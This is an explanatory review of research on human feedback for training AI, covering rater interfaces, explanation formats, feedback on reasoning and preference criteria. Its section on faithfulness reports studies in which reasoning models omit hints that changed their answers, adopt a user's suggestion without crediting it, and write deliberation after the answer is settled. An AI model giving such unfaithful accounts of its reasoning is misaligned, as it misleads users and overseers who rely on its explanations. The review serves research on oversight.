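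A plant biologist decided from the predictions and heat maps that the background was always a wrong reason. The researchers marked everything outside the leaf as irrelevant in every image and retrained the network with the penalty. The retrained network's heat maps covered only the leaf and often highlighted the disease spots. The researchers had no images without the misleading gel, so they replaced the background with a uniform colour and tested both networks again.

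| Background in the test images | Original network | Corrected network |
|---|---|---|
| Original gel | 99% | 95% |
| Average colour of the gel | 81% | 87% |
| Average colour of the whole image | 50% | 82% |

The corrected network scored four points lower than the original network on the original images, where the gel still indicated the answer. When the gel no longer indicated the answer, the corrected network did better, and with one of the replacement colours the original network performed at chance.

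The correction worked less well on ordinary colour versions of the same images. Accuracy fell from 89% to 87%, and no setting of the penalty completely stopped the network from using the background. On the full images, the corrected network had relied mainly on wavelengths that ordinary colour images don't contain. A rater can mark a clue as irrelevant, but the model then needs another clue in the data to use instead.

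The biologist gave a single rule as feedback, which the software could apply to every image because leaf and gel are easy to separate. She needed to know only that gel is not part of the plant, not what early infection looks like. The experiment shows how much a correct rule can achieve, but it doesn't measure how accurately people would mark irrelevant regions by hand. Schramowski and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on accurate feedback and faithful explanations, and that experts don't always know the right reasons.

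A separate survey of 106 people tested whether people notice wrong reasons behind right answers. Participants learned a simple rule for classifying black-and-white patterns, then watched a simulated model improve from 50% to 100% accuracy. Their trust that it had learned the rule rose if they saw no explanations or correct ones. It did not rise significantly if the explanations pointed to the wrong squares, even when every answer was right. Unlike the people in the income experiment who accepted wrong guesses, these participants knew the rule and could check the explanations against it.

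### When raters repeat the model's reasons

Explanations may also influence the reasons people give in their feedback. In *Revealing the AI's Reasoning in Human-in-the-Loop Systems*, Buck, Knehr and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised online experiment in which people gave feedback to an image classifier. One group saw only the classifier's predictions, and the other also saw explanations. People who saw explanations engaged more with the task, but their rationales were closer to the model's. The similarity also varied with confidence.

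If a rater would have named the same features without seeing the model's explanation, their agreement gives the developer some assurance that the model's reasons are sound. But such agreement can't explain the difference between Buck and colleagues' groups. They assigned people at random, so raters who already agreed with the model should have been about equally common in both, and the explanations must have changed what some people said.

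Such a change can be an improvement. A heat map may draw the rater's attention to a small lesion they had missed, just as the bar charts in the income experiment prompted comments about details other than occupation. The explanation then leads the rater to give a better rationale, which naturally resembles the model's.

The developer loses information when an explanation displaces a rater's own, different knowledge. Suppose, without an explanation, eight out of ten biologists would point to the spots on a leaf and two to the gel. After seeing a heat map centred on the gel, five point to the gel. The developer sees an even split and can't tell that most experts would have rejected the model's reason. Asking more people won't recover that information if they all see the same heat map, because their judgements are no longer independent.

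In explanatory interactive learning, a rater can do harm without repeating a wrong reason. If she accepts the heat map and marks nothing, every A in the penalty is zero, and the software treats the gel as a legitimate clue. Her label is correct, so her feedback would still score well on the usual measure, agreement with a reference.

Resemblance alone therefore can't show whether an explanation helped. We would also need to know what the rater thought beforehand and whether the model's reason was sound. Ghai and colleagues suggest, but did not test, having people make their own judgement before they see the explanation, or showing only part of it so that it doesn't reveal the guess. Developers could also include some explanations that they know to be wrong, like the grey patches on the digits, and count how many raters reject them. These precautions take more of the raters' time. They matter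 most in active learning, where people judge the cases on which the model's guess is least reliable.

### Which corrections repay the effort

Feedback on reasons takes longer to give than a label, so its value depends partly on how well a simpler answer would have worked. *Comparison of Text-Based Inputs for Human-in-the-Loop Feedback in Vision–Language Models* (Shahriari, Hashky and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways to correct descriptions of short videos. Participants saw a clip with a sentence such as "Person carries bags of books up the stairs". Depending on their group, they said whether the sentence was accurate, selected the wrong words, replaced the wrong words ("bags of books" with "paper towels"), or wrote free text. Half of the descriptions contained errors. The analysis covered 136 people, who reviewed up to 100 clips in 30 minutes for extra credit.

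Yes/no answers were the fastest to give, followed by selecting words. Replacing words and writing free text took the longest, with no significant difference between them overall. The researchers then used the feedback to train two video models from 2023 and 2024 to judge whether a description was accurate.

| Feedback | Accuracy of LLaVA-NeXT-Video | Accuracy of Video-LLaVA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% |
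| Yes or no | 80% | 65% |
| Selecting wrong words | 80% | 57% |
| Replacing wrong words | 84% | 68% |
| Free text | 90% | 75% |

Free text produced the most accurate models, but yes/no answers took much less work and achieved 40 of the 50 percentage points gained for LLaVA-NeXT-Video and 25 of the 35 for Video-LLaVA. Selecting which words were wrong took longer than answering yes or no, and accuracy was no better for one model and worse for the other. Shahriari and colleagues suggest that people may disagree about exactly which words are wrong, which makes their selections a less consistent signal.

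These figures are weak evidence of how much the models learned. The test used only ten clips, so small differences may not be meaningful. The researchers also put the user's feedback in the prompt, next to the description the model had to judge. If the user had answered "no", the model could get the right answer by repeating it, without learning to check videos. The results are better evidence of how well the models could use feedback about a clip than of how they would perform on clips nobody had reviewed.

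The ranking also depends on how long people work. Free text had the highest quality scores at first, partly because the scoring gave extra credit for added details. In the last quarter of the session, people wrote free text faster and its quality dropped. Selecting or replacing words stayed steadier in quality and scored higher by then. Shahriari and colleagues therefore suggest free text for early exploration and word-level corrections for longer sessions.

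They also had a language model, Llama 3, turn the simpler feedback into full sentences, to get the benefits of free text without asking participants to write it. When participants had replaced words in the description, this raised Video-LLaVA's accuracy from 68% to 82%, because the replacements already supplied the right content. When participants had answered yes or no, Llama 3 had to invent what was wrong with the description, and Video-LLaVA's accuracy fell from 65% to 26%.

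## Question answering: which form of reasoning people can repair

The people who corrected video descriptions saw no reasoning, so they could comment only on the finished sentence. If a system writes out its reasoning for an answer, people can comment on the step that went wrong. In *What if you said that differently?*, Malaviya, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested whether the format of the reasoning affects how well such comments work. They had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old, explain its answers in five formats. People then commented on the explanations behind wrong answers, and the model tried again.

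### Answering from the rationale alone

A language model usually has the whole passage available when it answers, so its answer may not depend on the reasons it gives. Malaviya and colleagues linked the two by splitting the task into two stages. GPT-3.5 first reads a passage and a question and writes a rationale. In a separate request, it receives the question and the rationale, but not the passage, and writes the answer.

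The passage can now affect the answer only through the rationale. If the rationale leaves out a crucial name, the second stage can't look it up, but it can use the name if someone adds it. The link between rationale and answer is still imperfect, because the model may fall back on things it learned in training, or the first stage may choose an answer for some other reason and write a rationale that leads to it.

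The design can also reduce accuracy. On general reading questions, GPT-3.5 gave exactly the right answer 70.3% of the time when it saw the passage, and between 54.3% and 68.6% of the time when it saw only a rationale, depending on the format. On questions about medical research, it scored 69.3% with the passage and between 46.7% and 70.2% with only a rationale, so the best format slightly improved accuracy.

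### The same passage in five formats

One of the general questions is who revived Eshmun, the Phoenician god of healing. In the passage, the goddess Astarte sees the young Eshmun hunting and pursues him until he mutilates himself and dies. She then revives him, but the question is difficult because the sentence about his revival calls her "the grieving goddess" instead of naming her.

| Format | What the rationale contains |
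|---|---|
| Marked-up quotations | The sentence about the revival, with "[Astarte]" inserted after "the grieving goddess" |
| Annotated report | Quotations about the hunt and the revival, each with a conclusion: Astarte saw Eshmun in the woods, and Astarte was the grieving goddess |
| Fixed procedure | A series of preset operations: extract the relevant sentences, match the person in the question to "the grieving goddess", match "the grieving goddess" to Astarte |
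| Subquestions | Smaller questions with answers, such as who saw Eshmun's beauty and whether she also revived him |
| Decision tree | Yes/no questions, such as whether the grieving deity is Astarte, with a different outcome for each answer |

Marked-up quotations show where the information came from but no steps of reasoning, while subquestions and decision trees show steps but don't have to quote the passage. The annotated report and the fixed procedure both show steps and quote the passage. The annotated report lets the model draw any conclusion in ordinary language, whereas the fixed procedure only lets it extract sentences, work out what a phrase refers to, or answer a subquestion to find a particular item.

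### Comments on wrong answers

For the repair study, Malaviya and colleagues chose 98 general and 111 medical questions that GPT-3.5 had answered wrongly in all five formats. They collected one comment on each rationale, or 490 comments on general questions and 555 on medical ones. Participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for research, and those who commented on medical questions worked in healthcare.

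Each participant saw the passage, the question, the correct answer, and all five rationales with the wrong answers they had led to. Comments could not give away the correct answer, and the researchers excluded those that did. One question asked for the first name of the person whose son was a bachelor diplomat, and the model had stopped at the son, Charles. Participants filled in a form with four parts, which for this question went roughly as follows:

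1. **Location of the error:** step 1.
2. **Type of error:** the rationale has too little information.
3. **Description:** Charles is the diplomat, but the question asks about his parent.
4. **Suggestion:** look in the earlier sentences for Charles's parent, then give that person's first name.

GPT-3.5 used the comment and the passage to rewrite the rationale, then answered from the new rationale alone. The researchers checked by hand whether the new rationale incorporated the comment and whether the final answer was right.

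| Format | Comment incorporated, general | Right answer, general | Comment incorporated, medical | Right answer, medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked-up quotations | 50% | 29.7% | 71% | 15.0% |
| Annotated report | 52% | 38.3% | 63% | 20.4% |
| Fixed procedure | 58% | 38.6% | 56% | 8.7% |
| Subquestions | 49% | 36.5% | 59% | 14.3% |
| Decision tree | 56% | 37.5% | 70% | 17.1% |

On general questions, the fixed procedure had the highest repair rate, but its lead was negligible. The percentages are consistent with 22 repairs in 57 attempts for the fixed procedure and 23 in 60 for the annotated report. Only the marked-up quotations did clearly worse than the rest. On medical questions, the differences were larger. The fixed procedure had the lowest repair rate, and the annotated report led to more than twice as many right answers as the fixed procedure did.

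A question about whether a lack of vitamin D is related to osteochondritis dissecans, a joint disorder, suggests why. The patients in the passage had low vitamin D, but the researchers had no control group, so nobody could tell whether people without the disorder had low levels too. A healthcare worker pointed this out. In an annotated report, the model can add the objection to its conclusions. The fixed procedure has no operation for noting that a study lacks something, and there is no sentence to extract because the passage doesn't mention a control group.

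Incorporating a comment often didn't correct the answer. With marked-up quotations, 71% of the new medical rationales incorporated the comment, but only 15% of the answers were right. The comment may have described a real flaw that didn't cause the wrong answer, or the second stage may have drawn the wrong conclusion from a sound rationale, a problem that correcting the rationale can't fix. In rewriting the rationales, GPT-3.5 also sometimes changed quotations so that they no longer matched the passage, and some of these invented quotations led to right answers.

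Malaviya and colleagues also tested questions on which only three of the five formats had failed. These were easier to repair. The ranking on general questions did not hold up, with subquestions first at 72.7% and the decision tree last at 38.1%. On medical questions, the annotated report still led at 45.2%, while the decision tree fell to last place at 13.6%, even though 89% of its new rationales had incorporated the comment. These comparisons are rough because each format's figure covers a different set of questions.

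### Ease, trust and repair

Participants rated marked-up quotations the easiest format to comment on, probably because it takes little effort to say that a quotation leaves something out. Healthcare workers also spent the least time on this format, averaging 6.3 minutes compared with 8.2 for the decision tree. But comments on marked-up quotations repaired the fewest general answers and only a middling share of medical ones. Across the formats, ease ratings did not correlate with repair rates, so a company that chose the interface users found easiest to correct could end up with feedback that repairs fewer answers.

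A separate study measured understanding and trust, this time using only questions where all five formats had led to the right answer. Forty people rated rationales for general questions and 44 rated rationales for medical ones. On general questions, people best understood and most trusted the annotated report and the fixed procedure. On medical questions, they preferred the annotated report and subquestions. They rated quotations from the source and depth of reasoning as the most valuable features of a rationale.

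The annotated report did well in both studies. Subquestions were among the most trusted formats on medical questions, but comments on them repaired only 14.3% of wrong answers. Participants in the trust study saw no wrong answers, so their ratings can't show whether a format helps people notice errors or makes errors more convincing.

The repair study didn't test this either. Its participants knew that every answer was wrong and what the right answer was, whereas most users would first have to find the error. Even with this advantage, most repairs failed. The study also had no condition in which GPT-3.5 rewrote its rationale without a comment. The larger model that Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested fixed most planted errors without help, so some of the repairs credited to comments may have happened only because GPT-3.5 got a second attempt.

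The statistical test was also lenient. Malaviya and colleagues accepted a difference between formats at p < 0.1 rather than the usual 0.05, so two equally good formats would appear to differ about one time in ten. Five formats make ten pairs on each set of questions, so chance alone could produce about one apparent difference per set.

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), 125 people checked solutions to mathematics problems. Interactive formats made them better at locating faulty steps, and a graph of the steps gave the highest accuracy. The software in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) checks steps automatically and draws how an error spreads to later ones. Both papers concern subjects where a step is usually either right or wrong, unlike the judgement about the missing control group.

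### Accurate feedback that newer models don't use

More capable models make better use of detailed comments, but they still leave some errors uncorrected. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten attempts at each problem. After every wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini, which had the correct answer, explained the mistake without revealing the answer.

Models improved much more with detailed feedback than when told only that their answers were wrong. With detailed feedback, Llama-4-Maverick, a model from 2025, eventually solved 73.3% of problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition, which was 26.7 percentage points more than with the simpler feedback. But even the best models finished 15% to 25% below the accuracy that Jiang and colleagues calculated for a model that used all the feedback on AIME problems. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions,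 the gap was 3% to 8%. The researchers found that most of the remaining errors came from models failing to incorporate clear and accurate feedback. On multiple-choice questions, models often chose the same one or two options again after being told they were wrong.

Jiang and colleagues, like Malaviya's team, corrected only wrong answers, but real users also object to right ones. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), researchers told a chemistry model that its answers were wrong, whether or not they were. The model abandoned 22% to 32% of its correct answers and replaced only about 6% of its wrong answers with correct ones. If such a model got 40 answers out of 100 right, telling it that all 100 were wrong would lose at least nine right answers and gain about four. A bare "wrong" acted as an instruction to change the answer, whereas a comment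 that gives a reason at least offers something to check.

### How faithful today's written reasoning is

Many current models write long reasoning before they answer, but they don't use the two-stage design. They still have access to the question and any source material when they answer, so the answer can depend on things the reasoning leaves out. Training doesn't prevent this. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) explains that developers mainly reward these models for reaching the right answer, which encourages reasoning that helps them get there but doesn't require it to be a valid derivation.

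Researchers often test faithfulness by asking a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that someone favours option B. If the hint changes the answer, a faithful explanation should mention it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues (2025), found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

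In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions. The rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and depended more on a model's training than on its size. Different ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

Models acknowledged hints that appealed to someone's opinion 53.9% of the time, among the lowest rates for any type of hint. This matters for feedback because a user who disputes an answer often suggests another. The model may adopt the suggestion and justify it without mentioning the user, who then sees what looks like independent support for their own view.

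People's feedback also depends on how much of the model's writing they see. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer. In 55.4% of them, the model mentioned the hint in the reasoning it wrote before answering but not in the answer itself. Someone who read only the answer in those cases would have had no reason to comment on the hint. The researchers searched for keywords, so a mention doesn't prove that the model described the hint's influence correctly.

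A model can also keep writing out its reasoning after it has effectively settled on an answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared when signs of an answer appeared inside nine models with public weights and when the answer appeared in their text. The internal signs often came first, and the models went on writing what looked like further deliberation. A person who corrects one of those later steps is correcting text that did not produce the answer.

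Some written reasoning does affect the answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of each step by having a model continue 50 times from before the step and 50 times from after it, then comparing how often it reached its original answer. In one geometry solution, a remark about checking the coordinates of a point raised the chance of reaching that answer from about 52% to 94%, while a similar remark about checking the problem setup made no difference.

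When small Qwen3 models got mathematics problems wrong, they were rarely heading for the wrong answer from the start. This was true of 12.4% of wrong answers from the version that writes long reasoning and 1% to 3% from the versions that don't. Most wrong answers therefore developed during the reasoning, so there was usually a point at which a correction could have helped. Du and colleagues also trained a model to identify the important steps from the text, which it did reasonably well for wrong answers and poorly for right ones.

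People may find those steps harder to identify. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, showed 80 people a sentence from a model's reasoning and four earlier sentences. Participants had to pick the earlier sentence whose removal would change what the model wrote at that point. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. Spending longer on a question or having more experience with AI made no difference.

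However, the task was stranger than correcting an error. In one example, the sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters" depended on an earlier "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", and not on the sentence that had stated the distance. A person could correct a wrong distance without knowing this. The problems were also easy, and the models had solved them correctly. The result is a reason to avoid asking people which step caused an answer, but it is weaker evidence about whether they can recognise a false statement.

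### Comments aimed at the wrong cause

If a model's rationale is unfaithful, an accurate comment on it may not correct the answer. Suppose a newer model answers "yes" to the vitamin D question because its training data contained many articles linking vitamin deficiencies to disease, but its rationale cites the patients' low levels. The healthcare worker replies that the study had no control group. The model adds a sentence about control groups and still answers "yes", because its answer was never based on the patients' levels.

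Training on the comment could do more lasting damage. The model might learn to mention control groups in its rationales without them affecting its answers. Its reasoning would then look better to the next person who checked it, and the original fault would be harder to find.

Some comments depend less than others on whether the model's explanation is faithful. The comment "the study had no control group, so it can't show a link" gives the model a fact and an argument, which "step 3 is wrong" does not. With these in its input, the model may change its answer whatever caused the first one. The description and suggestion in Malaviya's form therefore probably depend less on faithfulness than the location of the error does. A developer can also test a flagged step, as Du and colleagues did, by rerunning the model from before and after it, although 50 reruns on each side would take a lot of compute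 for routine use.

Another approach is to edit the reasoning itself, as people could in *Deep Interaction*. *Co-FactChecker* (Sahnan, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) turns an expert's comment into edits that delete or rewrite faulty steps or add guidance, and the model continues from the edited text. In an ordinary conversation, the faulty step stays in the model's input and may keep influencing the answer. Sahnan and colleagues prove that editing can do better than commenting in conversation, but their proof assumes that a faulty step left in the input keeps some influence however good the comment is.

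Editing had a small measured advantage over conversation. In simulations, an AI with access to published fact-checks wrote the comments, and the software sorted claims into categories such as "mostly true". Editing produced F1 scores of 0.28 and 0.32 on two sets of claims, compared with 0.24 and 0.28 for conversation, and neither difference was statistically significant. When the software could add guidance but not delete or rewrite anything, it still scored 0.26 and 0.31. The advantage narrowed with some larger models.

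Five people, two of them professional fact-checkers, then tried both methods on 14 claims and generally preferred editing, partly because it left them with one coherent account to read. But one participant took a couple of rounds to realise that the software was changing the existing reasoning. For another, the software misread a comment and made the wrong edits, after which the reasoning went wrong and was difficult to correct.

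## Choosing between two outputs: showing the differences and explaining the question

RLHF relies on preference comparisons, which are quicker to give than comments on a rationale. Raters still make mistakes, because they have to read both answers, remember what each one said and work out where they differ. They may also disagree about what "better" means. Researchers have tried to reduce the mistakes by changing how the answers are displayed, and the disagreement by explaining what to judge.

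In *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment*, Shi (2026) argues that researchers usually treat the interface as an implementation detail. Early interfaces for language models showed plain text. Raters for a well-known Anthropic dataset chose between two replies shown side by side, and raters for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, ranked four to nine replies.

### Replies as lists of claims

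Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *DxHF*, built an interface that breaks two long replies into short claims and lines them up for comparison. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt, and a rater has to choose between two replies of several paragraphs. DxHF prepares them in three steps:

1. **Extract the claims.** GPT-4 splits every sentence into claims that each hold one piece of information, and keeps the original wording where it can. "Blot the stain and soak the shirt in cold water" becomes "blot the stain" and "soak the shirt in cold water".
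2. **Fade the less relevant claims.** Another model scores each claim from 0 to 1 for its relevance to the conversation. The lower the score, the paler the text, so a remark about the history of winemaking would turn light grey.
3. **Link similar claims.** The software compares the meaning of the claims in the two replies and draws a line between similar ones, with a keyword from GPT-4 as a label. It might link "soak the shirt in cold water" to "soak the shirt in hot water", which would show the rater exactly where the replies disagree.

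The full replies stay on the screen, and pointing at a claim highlights the passage it came from. Raters can also sort the claims by relevance, or hide them and just read the replies. DxHF doesn't recommend either reply, unlike the income-prediction software that showed raters the model's guess.

### A small gain in accuracy

Shi and colleagues tested DxHF with 160 native English speakers from Prolific. Each person judged which of two replies was more helpful in ten conversations, five with DxHF and five with an ordinary side-by-side display. The conversations came from the Anthropic dataset, and an answer counted as correct if it matched the crowd workers' original choice. The researchers left out short replies, pairs of very different lengths and questions that required specialist knowledge.

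People were right 61.6% of the time with the ordinary display and 66.3% of the time with DxHF. The gain was statistically significant and amounts to about one more correct answer in every 21 comparisons. DxHF added an average of 18 seconds to each comparison.

That may be worthwhile. A developer could instead have three people judge each pair with the ordinary display and take the majority answer. If each person were right 61.6% of the time, their mistakes were independent, and all pairs were equally hard, the majority would be right 67% of the time. One person using DxHF does about as well, without the developer paying two more people to read both replies. Real raters tend to get the same hard pairs wrong, so voting would probably improve accuracy by less than this.

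The gain was larger, at 6.4 points, among the 138 people who rated their certainty below 5 out of 5. Shi and colleagues take this as a sign that DxHF helps people who are unsure. If both gains are averages over participants, the other 22 people must have done about 6 points worse with DxHF. But they made only 110 judgements with each display, so the difference is six or seven answers. People also rated their certainty after using the display, so the display may have influenced their ratings.

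Shi and colleagues also ran a simulation in which a language model scored replies for helpfulness, either whole or claim by claim, and simulated raters chose between them with varying amounts of randomness. Scoring claims helped when the raters were fairly random, which seems to support the idea that DxHF suits unsure people. However, the paper describes the claim scores as averaged, while its formulas add them up, which by itself makes choices less random. Suppose one reply scores 0.6 and the other 0.5. With the randomness setting at 1, a simulated rater picks the better reply 52.5% of the time. If each reply has ten claims with those scores, the totals are 6 and 5, and the rater picks the better reply 73% of the time with no new information about either.

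To find out which features mattered, the researchers had another 36 people make three comparisons with each of three versions. Accuracy was 66.7% with the full version, 65.7% without links and 63% without fading. Each version was used for only 108 comparisons, so people got one more right with the full version than without links, and four more than without fading. Chance could easily explain these differences. People rated the full version most useful, and the ratings differed significantly between versions. No version split the replies into claims without also fading or linking them, so it is unclear how much the splitting contributes.

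### What a list of claims can hide

The crowd workers who supplied the reference answers read ordinary replies and may have missed things themselves. If they preferred a confident reply that contained a false claim, the study would mark a DxHF user wrong for spotting the claim and choosing the other reply. Shi and colleagues observe that DxHF brought people's answers closer to the consensus, which is an improvement only where the consensus is right. They also did not train a chatbot on the feedback to see whether it improved.

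Another risk is that the model choosing which claims to fade may fade an important one because it seems irrelevant to the question. Suppose one reply about the wine stain recommends bleach and warns that mixing it with vinegar gives off toxic gas. The model might give the warning a low score because it has little to do with wine, and the rater might then skip the most important sentence on the screen. As with a heat map that every rater sees, collecting more answers won't correct the error. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the model could introduce bias. They keep the full text available as a safeguard, but this only helps raters who read it.

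Splitting a reply into claims also removes its tone and makes its coherence harder to judge. A kind reply and a curt one can produce the same list of claims. One participant warned that the analysis could mislead people who didn't also read the entire text, and Shi and colleagues say that DxHF does not suit judgements of tone, style or coherence. Many participants preferred DxHF for complicated questions, while some found it distracting for simple ones.

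DxHF also leaves raters to decide what "more helpful" means. Two raters can understand every claim the same way and still choose different replies because one wants a quick fix and the other wants to protect the shirt.

### Two meanings of "better"

The meaning of "better" matters especially when raters compare short clips of behaviour that stop before the task is finished. A clip may look good because of what happens in it, or because it leaves the system in a good position. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations could get people to judge clips by one of these criteria.

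Their main task was a game in which a van makes deliveries on a grid. In a simplified version, the van loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 point for collecting a single coin, and gains 50 points for reaching its destination, which ends the game. The destination is 10 moves away. In clip A, the van makes three moves away from the destination and collects the coin. In clip B, it makes three moves towards the destination.

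Partial return is the reward collected during the clip. Regret is the value lost by not playing as well as possible:

*Regret = best total from the start − (partial return + best total from where the clip ends)*

From the start, the van does best by driving straight to its destination, for a total of 50 − 10 = 40 points.

| | Partial return | Best total from where the clip ends | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
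| Clip A | −3 + 1 = −2 | 50 − 13 = 37 | 40 − (−2 + 37) = 5 |
| Clip B | −3 | 50 − 7 = 43 | 40 − (−3 + 43) = 0 |

Clip A has the higher partial return, but clip B has the lower regret, so the two criteria favour different clips.

A learning algorithm needs to know which criterion the rater used. It doesn't know the rewards and has to infer them from people's choices, using a preference model, which is a formula for how likely people are to choose each clip. The most common preference model uses partial return:

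*Probability of choosing A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(partial return of A − partial return of B)))*

Clip A's partial return is 1 point higher, so the formula predicts that people will choose it 73% of the time. The regret version instead uses B's regret minus A's, which is −5, so it predicts that people will choose clip B more than 99% of the time.

Suppose a rater chooses clip B because it shows better driving. Both clips contain three moves, and the only other thing in either is the coin in clip A. An algorithm that assumes partial return and is given the penalty for a move would infer that coins are bad. Now suppose another rater chooses clip A because of the coin. An algorithm that assumes regret would infer that the coin is worth more than 6 points, enough to justify a detour of six extra moves. Both raters had sensible reasons, but the algorithms would learn something false from their choices.

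This problem hardly arises when people compare complete chatbot replies, because there are no later steps to consider. It could arise if they compared two half-finished attempts to book a trip, one with a cheap flight already paid for and the other with a better plan. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect their approach to be most useful for training language models on longer tasks like this.

### Three ways to explain the criterion

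Earlier research had found that regret describes people's choices better than partial return does. But partial return makes it simpler to learn a reward function, so developers have a reason to want people to use it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught participants the rewards in the delivery game, had them compare clips of up to three moves, and tried to steer them towards one criterion or the other in three ways:

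- **Showing the quantities.** The screen displayed the partial return or the regret of each clip, without telling people to use it.
- **Training people.** Participants learned to calculate the quantity and practised on other maps with feedback. The question then named the criterion, for example "which path has the highest score so far?"
- **Rewording the question.** The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The other groups answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" (for partial return) or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" (for regret).

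The table shows how often people chose the clip that the criterion favoured, with and without each intervention.

| | People per group | Partial return: without | Partial return: with | Regret: without | Regret: with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantities | 39–43 | 48.6% | 75.3% | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training, same game | 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, new game | 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% | 72.9% | 72.6% |
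| Rewording the question | 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Showing the quantities had a large effect on both criteria, but developers can't use this intervention in practice. Calculating either quantity requires the true rewards, which are what developers collect comparisons to learn. The researchers included the intervention to find out whether people would follow a criterion when they had all the information it required.

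Training also worked for both criteria when people judged clips from the game they had trained on. Because the question also named the criterion, the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect came from the training. In a follow-up, people trained on the delivery game and then judged clips from a spaceship game with different rewards. Those who had learned partial return still applied it, but training in regret no longer made a difference.

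People can work out partial return by adding up what happened in the clip, but to work out regret they also have to plan the best route from where the clip ends. In the spaceship game, people trained in regret found it harder to concentrate than those trained in partial return. They rated their ability to work out regret at 4.6 out of 7, while the other group rated theirs for partial return at 6.0. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning regret and then a second game tired people out, and suggest teaching people to judge regret by intuition rather than calculate it. The untrained group already matched regret 72.9% of the time, which also left less room for improvement.

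Rewording the question takes the least work of the interventions and had the weakest effect. It moved people significantly towards partial return but not towards regret. In another version of the game, tunnels sent the van to a random place, so a good decision could turn out badly. The researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider where the van ended up as well as the rewards it had collected. Instead, the question moved people significantly towards regret, which measures the quality of the decisions regardless of luck. Developers therefore need to test a new wording before they rely on it. They can also make the question more specific, for example by having a robot name the feature it is unsure of.

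### Better agreement and better learning

Agreement with a criterion is useful only if it leads to a better reward function. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore trained reward functions on people's choices and counted how often a van guided by them drove almost as well as possible. Most of the interventions improved this figure, but the researchers judged the improvement from graphs, without a statistical test.

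Training in partial return was an exception. In the delivery game, it brought people's choices much closer to the criterion but led to worse reward functions than no training. The researchers attribute this to a weakness of partial return. If two clips each contain three moves, adding 2 points to the reward for every move raises both totals by 6 and leaves the difference unchanged. Comparing the clips therefore can't show whether a move loses 1 point or earns 1 point. The distinction matters because a van that earned a point for every move would get the highest score by driving around forever. Clips that end early can distinguish these cases, but only 72 of the 500 pairs included one.

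In the spaceship game, the learned reward functions improved after people were trained in regret, even though their choices matched regret no better than before. With so few people, this result may be due to chance.

The samples were even less informative than their size suggests. The statistical tests treated several hundred choices as separate pieces of evidence, although only nine or ten people in each group had made them. The researchers also excluded 19 of 49 participants in the first training experiment and 33 of 60 in the experiment on wording because they misunderstood the game or didn't pay attention. In the training experiment, they excluded 9 of the 19 people in the control group but only 1 of the 11 trained in regret, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than their training. The larger experiment, in which people saw the quantities, is more convincing evidence that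 explanations can change how people compare clips.

### Changing a preference or its expression

One objection is that such training creates the preferences it is meant to measure. If a developer tells people that the better path is always the one with the higher score so far, they will unsurprisingly prefer higher scores. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they do not try to change what people value, only how people express it in a comparison. On this view, changing the criterion is like switching from Fahrenheit to Celsius. The number changes but the temperature does not, and anyone who knows the scale can interpret the reading.

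Some of their results support this reply. After the first training experiment, participants rated how often they agreed with the criterion they had learned, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 6.3 for regret and 4.2 for partial return. People trained in partial return followed a rule they only partly agreed with, which suggests the training changed their answers more than their opinions.

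But in the game, it was easy to separate people's values from how they expressed them, because the researchers had told everyone what a coin and a move were worth. Nobody assigns values to people comparing two ways for a robot to help an elderly relative. They may only work out how much they value speed, safety and privacy as they compare. An experiment with assigned values can't rule out that explaining a criterion beforehand would influence what they decide.

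The reply also requires the algorithm to assume which criterion people used. If people choose clip A because they were trained to consider only the score so far, an algorithm that assumes they judged by regret will overestimate the value of coins. Developers who reuse or share comparisons therefore need to keep a record of the question people were asked and the training they received.

### Knowing that an answer will train an AI

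People's answers can also change when they learn what will happen to their feedback, even if nobody gives them a criterion. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) tested this with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything.

The researchers analysed results from 213 people, who each responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. Half of the offers came from an AI and half from other people. The researchers told about half of the participants that their responses would train an AI they would face in a later session, and displayed a webcam icon as a reminder. These participants rejected more of the unfair offers, which the researchers defined as $3 or less, but accepted fairer offers about as often as the other participants did.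 Rejecting a $3 offer cost them at most 15 cents, because participants received only 5% of their winnings from one randomly chosen round.

In a second experiment, Treiman and colleagues told some participants that only other people would face the AI. These participants also rejected more unfair offers, so the hope of better treatment in the later session probably doesn't fully explain the effect. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports the same effect in its five experiments. When people who had trained an AI played again, they continued to reject more unfair offers, even though the researchers had told them that their responses would no longer be used for training.

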